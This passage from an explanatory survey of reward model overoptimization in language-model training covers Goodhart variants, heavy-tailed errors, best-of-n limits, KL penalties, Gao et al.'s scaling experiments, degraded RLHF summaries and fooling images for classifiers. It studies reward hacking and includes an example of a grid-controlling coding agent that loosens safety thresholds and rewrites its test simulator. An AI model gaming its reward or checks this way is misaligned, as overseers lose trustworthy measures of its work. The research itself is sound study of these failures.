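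In *causal* Goodhart, the measure rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. In Gao and colleagues' example, informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model learns to favor length, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this.

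The molecular smiley faces are an example of extremal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues suspect that extremal Goodhart also caused most of the decline in gold reward that they measured. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit.

### When rare errors are enormous

Even independent noise can do more harm than a normal distribution would suggest if it is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as in a power law. All other distributions, including the normal and the exponential, are light-tailed.

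In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed. For any average score, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches that score within that limit.

The proof constructs such a policy. To raise the average score by about c points, pick a very high score t and make responses that score above t appear with probability c/t. Leave the relative proportions of responses on each side of t unchanged. If P is the probability of exceeding t under the reference policy, the KL divergence is roughly

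(c/t) × ln((c/t)/P)

If c = 10 and t = 10,000, one response in 1,000 scores above 10,000. If P falls as 1/t³, it is one in a trillion, and the divergence is only about 0.02 nats. Raising t brings the divergence as close to zero as desired. With an exponential tail, where P = e^−t, the same gain requires about 10 nats, and no choice of t makes the divergence much smaller.

The policy in this example behaves like the reference policy 999 times in 1,000, so its average true value hardly changes unless true value is heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that an apparently huge improvement is worthless. The term doesn't imply that the policy does harm.

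The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together, which might still allow true value to rise. They are more worried about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed level. A policy could then raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme, and offset the added divergence by giving up quality in its other responses.

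Kwa and colleagues showed that the same problem arises outside KL divergence, when selecting only responses that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold far enough brings average true value back to the reference policy's level, because a huge score is then nearly always the result of a huge error. So if a moderate threshold improved quality, quality must fall as the threshold rises further. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise proved that the tail of the discrepancy between a measure and the true goal determines whether pushing the measure too far is useless or harmful.

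The predicted outcome is much better when the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error X and true value V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise average true value without limit. The reason is easiest to see when both tails fall faster than any exponential. The optimal KL-penalized policy then multiplies each response's probability by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). Since X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of true values. The policy's average true value is therefore the same as a perfect reward model would produce with the same β, and the errors only add KL divergence.

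This result depends heavily on independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 for responses whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails. But a mediocre response can reach a score of 10 by luck far more easily than a response with a true value of 10 can turn up. Under ever harder selection, average true value approaches 1 and stays there. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but selection still favors the best of the mediocre responses.)

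### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of the scores from two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the chatbot Llama 2 7B. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's for the chatbot's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. They judged the results overall to be consistent with light tails. Light-tailed scores suggest that the models' errors are light-tailed too, but don't prove it.

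Sampling can't reveal much about responses too rare to appear in the sample, so they also used an automated search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, while ordinary responses averaged 0.33. Llama would write it with probability e^−1340. That works out to about 10 nats per token, twice the rate the previous section's calculation assumed for gibberish. A policy that produced this sequence one time in a hundred would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats and raise its average score by only about 0.02 points.

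Kwa and colleagues warned that stronger methods might find larger errors, and the later attack by Zhang and colleagues did, though against a different reward model. The gibberish it found scored 26.3 points above good answers, but this doesn't show that the tail is heavy in the sense that matters for the theorem, which depends on the size of an error relative to its rarity. On the previous section's third set of assumptions, always producing the gibberish would require a KL divergence of 1,675 nats. Producing it one time in a hundred would require about 17 nats and gain about 0.26 points over good answers. Ordinary selection gains far more at the same KL divergence. Catastrophic Goodhart would require huge scores on texts that the reference policy is much more likely to write, and neither study found any.

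Light-tailed errors should prevent overoptimization if they are independent of true value, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors aren't independent, perhaps because optimizing for high error also brings out features that people dislike.

### When the highest-scoring responses are bad

A simple way to describe dependent errors is to rank the reference policy's responses by score and see how true reward changes along the ranking. As n grows, best-of-n sampling picks responses closer to the top. Khalaf and colleagues used this approach to work out when stronger selection must eventually reduce true reward.

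They found that the two ends of the ranking determine the overall pattern. If true reward rises with rank at the bottom but falls at the top, best-of-n first helps and then hurts. If it rises at both ends, more selection is always better, and if it falls at both ends, any selection hurts. If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, selection first hurts and then helps.

Khalaf and colleagues call their theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but a decline is inevitable only if true reward falls at the top of the ranking, which is not mathematically necessary. The theorem also includes the claim that the curve of true reward against n has at most one turning point, which isn't true in general.

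For a counterexample, suppose that a response is worth 1 if it ranks between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward of best-of-n is then

0.99^n − 0.9^n + 1 − 0.9999^n

This rises to about 0.71 at n = 25, falls below 0.06 at n = 500, and rises again to near 1 at n = 100,000. Smoothing the jumps slightly doesn't change the pattern. The claim is correct if true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking, which may often be a fair approximation. But an experiment that stops at n = 1,000 can't rule out a reversal among responses that the reference policy produces once in a million attempts.

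### Coverage and pessimism

Even if a reward model is accurate overall, a few large errors among its highest scores can lead best-of-N to select bad responses. Huang and colleagues measure a reward model's error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between its scores and the true rewards over the reference policy's own responses. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that one response in 400 has a true reward of 0 but a score of 1. If the reward model scores everything else correctly and below 1, ε is only √(1/400) = 0.05, but best-of-400 returns a response with a true reward of 0 63% of the time.

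Huang and colleagues proved that, in general, the worst-case loss from such errors grows as ε√n, up to a logarithmic factor. Sampling more responses also makes it more likely that a good one is among the candidates, so the best n balances the two effects. Developers rarely know the best n, and it may differ from prompt to prompt.

The other quantity in their theory is coverage. When a method is compared with some better policy, the coverage coefficient C is the ratio of a response's probability under the better policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the better policy's responses. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain kind of response one time in 50. If the better policy produces only that kind, in the same relative proportions, C is 50. A high coefficient means poor coverage. No method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than ε√C/4, however many samples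 it draws. With ε = 0.05 and C = 50, this bound is about 0.09.

Huang and colleagues designed an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism that matches this limit up to a constant factor. It aims for the distribution

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm draws a batch of responses to estimate λ. It then draws further responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, returning the first that it accepts.

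Under this algorithm, a response's multiplier grows linearly with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the linear multiplier can't be much larger than 1/β, however many samples the algorithm draws. Huang and colleagues recommend β = ε/√C, which is 0.025 when ε = 0.05 and C = 4. The worthless responses in the example can then become at most about 40 times as common, which keeps them to roughly 10% of the output. Under best-of-n, their share approaches 100% as n grows.

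Performance can still fall as the number of samples rises, but only down to a guaranteed level. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method kept its gains. Choosing β well requires estimates of ε and C, which developers seldom have. The guarantee also assumes that scores stay within a fixed range, but an ordinary reward model's scores aren't limited to one.

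### How much the comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of data allows. In their model, the gold rewards of all possible responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses admissible. Given M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no policy can improve on the reference policy's average by more than

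σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from the KL budget follows from a standard inequality. When rewards are normally distributed, the inequality bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data limit how well the policy can do, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are admissible. As far as anyone can tell, every other response has the average value. The policy therefore can't do better than the best of about 2pM random draws, whose value is at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)).

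When p = 1, a set of 300,000 comparisons limits the gain to about 5.2σ, and ten times as many comparisons raise that limit to only 5.6σ. With 300,000 comparisons, increasing the KL divergence beyond about 13 nats can't improve the gain further. Aouad and colleagues also constructed comparison sets that achieve gains of the same order as the limit. In their experiments, the best gain grew roughly as √(ln M), although ln M fit nearly as well.

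Aouad and colleagues prove their limits without saying what a badly behaved reward model would do beyond them. Their construction that comes close to the limit uses an ideal reward model, which scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. A response that nobody has compared gets the average score, so unfamiliar text can't score highest. According to the smiley-face argument, trained networks lack this property.

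### When optimization ends in catastrophe

Aouad and colleagues describe their model as close to one in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which leads to a much more pessimistic conclusion. In that earlier model, an agent knows its environment and chooses the policy that maximizes a fixed proxy reward for outcomes. The designer wants to know how much information about people's preferences the proxy must contain for the result to be safe.

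Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as any result below a safety threshold set between two levels. The higher level is the result of an agent acting without any knowledge of its environment or of people's preferences. Such an agent will probably achieve nothing and leave the world about as good as it was. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over. The lower level is the result of an extremely capable agent maximizing a randomly chosen reward function, which will rearrange the world in some way that people almost certainly won't value.

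One of their examples is a coding agent that runs an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, and it rewrites the simulator to keep passing the tests.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy must carry about true reward:

information ≥ D/p

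Here p is the highest average probability, across all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, where the average is over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold and one that does so with probability close to the value of optimizing a random reward. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits.

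Dividing by p, the probability that any given outcome is attainable, can make the required number of bits enormous. The designer needs a list of safe outcomes because any one of them may turn out to be unattainable. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, while an annotator's choice between two options supplies at most one bit.

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into cells that share a value. They argue that this may not help much, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But the cells are still independent of one another, whereas a short rule such as "avoid blackouts" covers a vast number of otherwise dissimilar outcomes. The information can also come from any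 source, including the human writing that developers use to pretrain a reward model. Four billion bits would be a lot to collect from annotators, but that writing contains far more, although only some of the writing bears on what people value.

The theorem is also weaker for a chatbot than for an agent acting in the world. If the outcome is just the text of an answer to one known prompt, the policy can produce any answer. Then p is 1, and the minimum shrinks to about 4 bits.

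The contrast with Aouad and colleagues comes mainly from how much each model assumes unexamined options are worth. Both models treat rewards as independent and make only a random subset of the possibilities available. Aouad and colleagues assume that an unexamined response is worth as much on average as one from the reference policy, so a lack of information only limits the gain. Marklund and colleagues assume that an unexamined outcome is on average far worse than leaving things alone, and that the agent will pursue it if the proxy ranks it highest.

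A KL penalty can keep a system closer to the first situation. Marklund and colleagues proved that, however little information about preferences is available, optimizing some proxy under a sufficiently tight constraint does better than acting blindly, provided that blind policies differ in how well they turn out. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It guarantees some improvement but doesn't provide a way to find the right constraint.

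### Plateau, decline or collapse

| True value under increasing optimization | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Independent errors, light tails, no upper limit on true value | Kwa and colleagues |
| Plateau | Limited comparisons, and an ideal reward model that gives unexamined responses an average score | Aouad and colleagues |
| Decline after a peak | True value rises at the bottom of the proxy ranking and falls at the top | Khalaf and colleagues |
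| Decline under best-of-n, in the worst case | Large errors on a small share of the reference policy's responses | Huang and colleagues |
| Collapse to the reference policy's level | Independent errors with much heavier tails than true value, and selection by a high threshold | Kwa and colleagues |
| Collapse below the value of doing nothing | Full optimization, too little information, and unexamined outcomes that are mostly bad | Marklund and colleagues |

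Several of these conditions produce the same rise and fall in gold reward at first, so we can't identify the cause of a decline just by measuring it. How far gold reward falls is more informative. If best-of-n sampling lowers average gold reward below its starting level, the errors can't be independent of quality, because independent errors of any size would leave it at or above that level.

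## Experiments that measure quality as optimization increases

Theory can't settle how large the errors of real reward models are, or whether ordinary training runs into them. To find out, researchers optimize a policy against a reward model by increasing amounts and measure gold reward at each stage. This is expensive with human judges, because detecting a small change in average quality takes many comparisons. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the expense by using a second reward model in place of human judges.

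### A reward model in place of human judges

The stand-in, or gold model, had 6 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns during training. It came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts. The response that the gold model scored higher always counted as preferred, so these labels contained no noise.

The procedure produced 100,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of them for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. Only one set of the reinforcement learning runs used a KL penalty. To make the scores comparable, they set the initial policy's average to 0 and the gold scores' standard deviation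 to 1.

This setup isolates one of the two failures in the smiley-face story. The gold model's scores are correct by definition, so if gold reward falls while the proxy score rises, the proxy has learned the wrong concept. This is true whether or not the gold model's judgments were a good target.

### Two curves

The proxy score kept rising as optimization increased, while gold reward rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas described the change in gold reward:

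best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how much the reward model's errors reduce quality later.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola with slope a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, chosen only for illustration, the formula gives these values:

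| n | KL divergence in nats | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The decline is slow because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In this example, a developer who overshot the best n by a factor of seven would lose about 5% of the gain.

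Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then tested it with n = 60,000, and it predicted the outcome well, though the formula has no derivation.

The curve for reinforcement learning bends down more gently. It peaks where ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero where ln d = a/b, which is about 2.7 times as far in d and 7.4 times as far in KL divergence. For best-of-n, the gain disappears at four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Both formulas also predict that losses grow without limit as d increases, but that goes well beyond the data.

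Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same rise or fall in gold reward. A policy can change in many ways that increase the divergence without affecting either score. Knowing how much divergence is safe for one method therefore doesn't help much in predicting what is safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first got less gold reward for the same proxy score, but its peak was higher.

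"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. This is a problem for developers, who can watch the proxy score throughout training but usually can't afford to keep measuring gold reward. The proxy score keeps rising after gold reward peaks, with no obvious sign of when the peak occurred.

### Bigger reward models, more comparisons, bigger policies

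Larger reward models gave better gold scores. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. In reinforcement learning, the same value of a fitted every reward model size, so the benefit came entirely from the lower b. A modest decrease in b can move the peak a long way. For example, if a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the best gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

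More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, per comparison. Averaged over several sizes, reward models that saw 2,000 comparisons once had a loss of 0.686. Seeing the same comparisons four times lowered it only to 0.684, while seeing 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger reward models didn't pass this threshold with much less data, and noted that other results inside OpenAI contradicted the finding.

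They also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, whatever their size and training data, and they found weak evidence for this. If this were true in general, an ordinary accuracy test would be more useful than the story of the tanks suggests, because it could at least rank reward models by how much optimization they can withstand.

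The most surprising result concerns policy size. Yudkowsky's argument suggests that a more capable optimizer should find a recognizer's errors sooner. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same too. This is some evidence against the worry for small policies, but two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and both are tiny by 2026 standards.

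### The KL penalty as early stopping

In the one set of runs with a KL penalty, the policy and the reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier along the same curve, much like stopping the run early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them.

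Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend heavily on their training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, already limits each update through clipping. Clipping seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though they did not know why.

Later experiments look more favorable to the KL penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained with PPO against an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. This result is compatible with the penalty working only as early stopping. Without a penalty, training continues past the peak in gold reward unless a developer stops it, and the developer needs a measure of gold reward to know when to stop. The penalty is therefore still valuable to developers who have no such measure.

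*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested several penalty strengths and found that gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed close to its starting point. The paper's explanation is that limiting this distance does not necessarily keep responses similar to the reward model's training data, since a policy can lose that similarity after a short move in one direction or keep it after a long move in another. A method that tracked the similarity directly avoided the decline in gold reward at larger divergences.

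### Human raters and the summaries they rejected

Quality also rises and then falls when people judge it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model learned from human comparisons of summaries. Moderate optimization against the reward model worked well. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries.

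Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of stronger optimization by training a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Human raters compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. The summaries improved under light optimization and then got worse, while the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually its scores were anti-correlated with the raters' preferences.

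The paper also includes summaries by the most heavily optimized policy. One Reddit user had posted about a landlord who had not repaired a refrigerator that had been broken for a month. The policy's summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The rest includes a claim that this is "negatively effecting" the lease, profanity aimed at the landlord, and a closing "pls halp". Other summaries follow nearly the same template. In the summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, he "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, at a cost to his academic progress.

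These summaries are difficult to classify. They are not alien exploits, because a reader can recognize them as attempts at a summary and recover the rough gist of the post. They don't seem mundane either. Human writers pad and flatter, but they don't summarize every problem in the same misspelled formula.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced this text, without any attack on the reward model or scrambling of the policy's vocabulary. Training started from a model that wrote decent summaries and moved it about 250 nats in KL divergence. At around fifty tokens per summary, that is roughly 5 nats per token, the rate assumed for gibberish in the earlier calculation of when a KL penalty fails. A path of rising scores therefore led from good prose to very strange text, at least for one small reward model from 2020.

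Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar decline when they optimized summaries for ROUGE, a fixed formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Under best-of-n, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of their reward models. Optimizing too hard can evidently reduce quality with fixed formulas as well as with learned measures of approval.

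### Noisy labels and consistent labels

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on general instructions with a 7-billion-parameter model and paid crowdworkers. When crowdworkers both supplied the training comparisons and judged the results, quality again rose and then fell. This happened with reinforcement learning, best-of-n and expert iteration, which trains a model on the outputs that best-of-n selects.

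The decline disappeared when a single version of GPT-4 did both jobs. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human raters 65% of the time, about as often as another human did, but it was much more consistent. Individual human judgments differed from the majority 35% of the time, while GPT-4's differed from its own majority only 10% of the time. The decline came back when Dubois and colleagues replaced the single version with 13 simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random.

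These results suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which then fails sooner. But noise can't be the whole cause, because gold reward fell even in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the labels had no noise. The runs with GPT-4 might also have declined with more optimization.

Human raters rated the policy trained on GPT-4's labels lower than GPT-4 did. In their comparisons, it beat an older OpenAI model 50% of the time, against 55% for the policy trained on human labels and 44% for the model that both started from. GPT-4 also rated best-of-1,024 much higher than reinforcement learning, while the human raters ranked reinforcement learning higher. If a quality curve never falls as optimization increases, that may just be because the judge and the reward model favor the same kinds of responses.

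The average response grew from 278 characters to 570 under best-of-16. The crowdworkers also tended to prefer longer responses, so some of this growth reflects their preferences rather than an error in the reward model.

### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons directly. The best-known method of this kind, direct preference optimization (DPO), relies on the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Subtracting one response's score from another's cancels the constant in that formula, which leaves

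r(A) − r(B) = β ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))

Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the policy's probabilities. Training the policy to predict the annotators' choices then replaces both steps, and the policy also serves as the reward model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO can also be overoptimized, even though it seems to leave no reward model to exploit. The experiments tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on Reddit summaries, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. As policies moved farther from the reference policy, their win rate rose and then fell. With weak constraints on KL divergence, they often did best after seeing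 only a quarter of the training data.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL divergence. But a curve quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't show which of the two formulas describes it.

The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Rafailov and colleagues also tried correcting for length. This changed the results at each level of divergence but did not prevent overoptimization, so the policies were exploiting other faults besides length.

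How accurately a DPO or SLiC policy predicted held-out choices had little or no relation to how good its summaries were. IPO policies showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better at both. This is evidence against using held-out accuracy to measure robustness, at least for these methods.

Their explanation of the decline is close to the argument in *Magical Categories*. In a simple example, a prompt has three possible responses, and annotators compare the first two twice, preferring each once. The best prediction is that people like the two equally. A policy that gives each a probability of one half makes this prediction, but so does a policy that gives both the same tiny probability and puts nearly everything on the third response, which no annotator has seen. Both policies have the same loss, so the data don't favor the first over the second.

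In a small simulation, Rafailov and colleagues confirmed that all three methods move substantial probability to sequences absent from the data. Unlike reinforcement learning, DPO never samples from the policy as it trains. If it lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, other responses must become more probable, and training doesn't score them.

### Newer and larger experiments

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues reused the original design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the first. Their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The comparisons covered 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with 300 pairs of responses for each. For testing, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, then either applied best-of-n to these responses or reweighted them using the formula for the optimal KL-penalized policy.

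For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward at any level of optimization. This peak grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. The pattern held for all three sizes, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and also when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

The implied returns on collecting more comparisons are poor. If the square-root law continued to hold, it would take about 1.2 billion comparisons to repeat the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000. Under a plain logarithmic law, it would take 150 million.

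The analysis doesn't establish whether gold reward fell or leveled off after the peak. Aouad and colleagues plot complete curves for some of the smallest proxies, but they measure only the peaks, not any later loss. They also trained no policies and instead chose among 8,192 responses, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. The experiment therefore could not have reached anything like the 250-nat summaries, even if the proxies would have badly misjudged them.

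Other recent experiments did find a decline. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), quality under standard best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in reinforcement learning with rubrics as the reward. In a medical run, gold reward peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while proxy reward rose to 72%. In a science run, gold reward fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The gold tests used questions outside the training set, where the decline was largest.

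Retraining the reward model during the process reduces the problem. Gao and colleagues had used their formula to estimate by how much. Suppose that a policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If a and b stay the same and the distances simply add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (a − b ln(d/k)) = d × (a − b ln d + b ln k)

Retraining therefore adds b × d × ln k, which is more than a single round gives but grows slowly with the number of rounds.

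Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured overoptimization over four rounds of training, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies, and a 410-million-parameter policy. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, especially when each new reward model was trained on all the comparisons collected so far. For most methods the gains flattened after three rounds, and every version still showed a little overoptimization after the fourth. Policies that kept their weights between rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Restarting from the original policy each round was safer but left less room for improvement.

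### What a gold score can hide

A gold model can share the proxy's mistakes. In the original experiments, both models used the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxy learned from the gold model's labels. If both overrate the same kind of bad response, optimizing toward it raises both scores, and the experiment records an improvement. Gao and colleagues list such correlation as one reason their results might not carry over to human judges. Shared errors would make overoptimization look milder than it is.

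In an example that illustrates the danger, they asked a policy "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and published the best-of-n answers, the ones that a proxy with 12 million parameters scored highest.

| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
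| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer, "sponge", turned up by n = 10, and further selection replaced it with wrong ones. But the gold model scored "pothole" above "sponge", so selecting from 30,000 samples raised the gold reward, even though most people would say it lost the right answer.

All five answers are more or less fluent English, as expected from best-of-n. The graph of average gold reward would look the same if the losses had come from gibberish. A drop of 0.1 in the average could mean that every response became slightly worse, or that one in a hundred became 10 points worse while the rest stayed the same. The second case would be much closer to the molecular smiley faces. Telling the two cases apart requires reading the responses, and the two studies published only the answers to this riddle and eight of the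 summaries that Stiennon and colleagues took from their most heavily optimized policy.

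## Image classifiers and the most face-like image

The most literal test of the smiley-face prediction comes from image classifiers. Years before developers trained chatbots on reward models, researchers were searching for the images that classifiers score highest. Anyone can tell at a glance whether an image shows a face, whereas reading thousands of optimized responses is slow.

### Climbing a classifier's score

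An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and gives a score to each class on a fixed list, such as "lion" or "starfish". During training, an algorithm works out how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect its errors, and adjusts the weights to reduce them. With the weights fixed, an algorithm can use the same calculus to work out how a small change in each pixel would affect the score for a chosen class.

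*Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) writes this search, called activation maximization, as

x* = argmax a(x)

where a(x) is the score of image x and x* is the image with the highest score. In practice, a program starts from a gray or random image and repeats the step

new x = x + η × (gradient of a at x)

The gradient lists how fast the score would rise as each pixel changed, and η sets the step size. Repeating the step leads to a peak in the score, though not necessarily the highest one.

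The program also needs a penalty to produce anything close to a real image. A common choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels and so discourages static. This penalty works much like a KL penalty for text, in that it supplies information the score lacks about what ordinary images look like.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tried the search with little or no such help on a handwritten-digit classifier and on AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. When they ran gradient ascent until AlexNet was 99.99% confident of the chosen class, the resulting images were mostly unrecognizable. Penalizing large pixel values made the images more recognizable but slightly lowered the network's confidence.

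They also tried evolution, which needs no access to the weights. A program mutated images at random and kept any that raised the network's confidence in some class. When each pixel mutated separately, the program took fewer than 50 generations to produce static for each of the ten digits that the digit network classified as that digit with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations its median confidence was only about 22%, although its confidence passed 99% for 45 of the classes.

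Evolving smooth, regular patterns instead of separate pixels worked far better. Median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to AlexNet's confidence in real photographs. Visitors to a public website had already used this method to breed recognizable pictures by repeatedly choosing the images they liked, and AlexNet often labeled them correctly. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognizable images too. But when the network's confidence replaced human choice, the winning "baseball" was red stitching on a white background, and the winning "remote control" was a grid of buttons. Many images repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence a little.

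These images would count as alien exploits because people who didn't know the intended class would not guess it, though some could see the connection once told. Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier learns only what separates one class from the others. Red stitching is enough to separate baseballs from the other 999 classes, so the classifier doesn't have to learn what the rest of the ball looks like. In their terms, the network estimates p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image, but not p(x), the probability of the image itself. A model of p(x) could assign a very low probability to an image of stitching on a blank background.

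A classifier's confidence can't exceed 100%, so these results show strange images that score as well as good photographs, but not one that scores far above every real image. The raw scores used to compute the percentages have no upper limit, and neither does a reward model's score.

Nguyen and colleagues made image classifiers harder to fool by averaging the confidence of three networks with different designs, but evolutionary search still found images that scored at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

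They also retrained the networks with the fooling images as a separate class. This did not help with digits, even after 15 rounds, when a quarter of the training images were fooling images. For photographs, it reduced the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures bred by people into the fooling class. It had apparently learned to detect the style of image that the evolution program draws, which is easier than learning to recognize a baseball. That gives no obvious protection against images found by a different kind of search.

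### Changes too small to see

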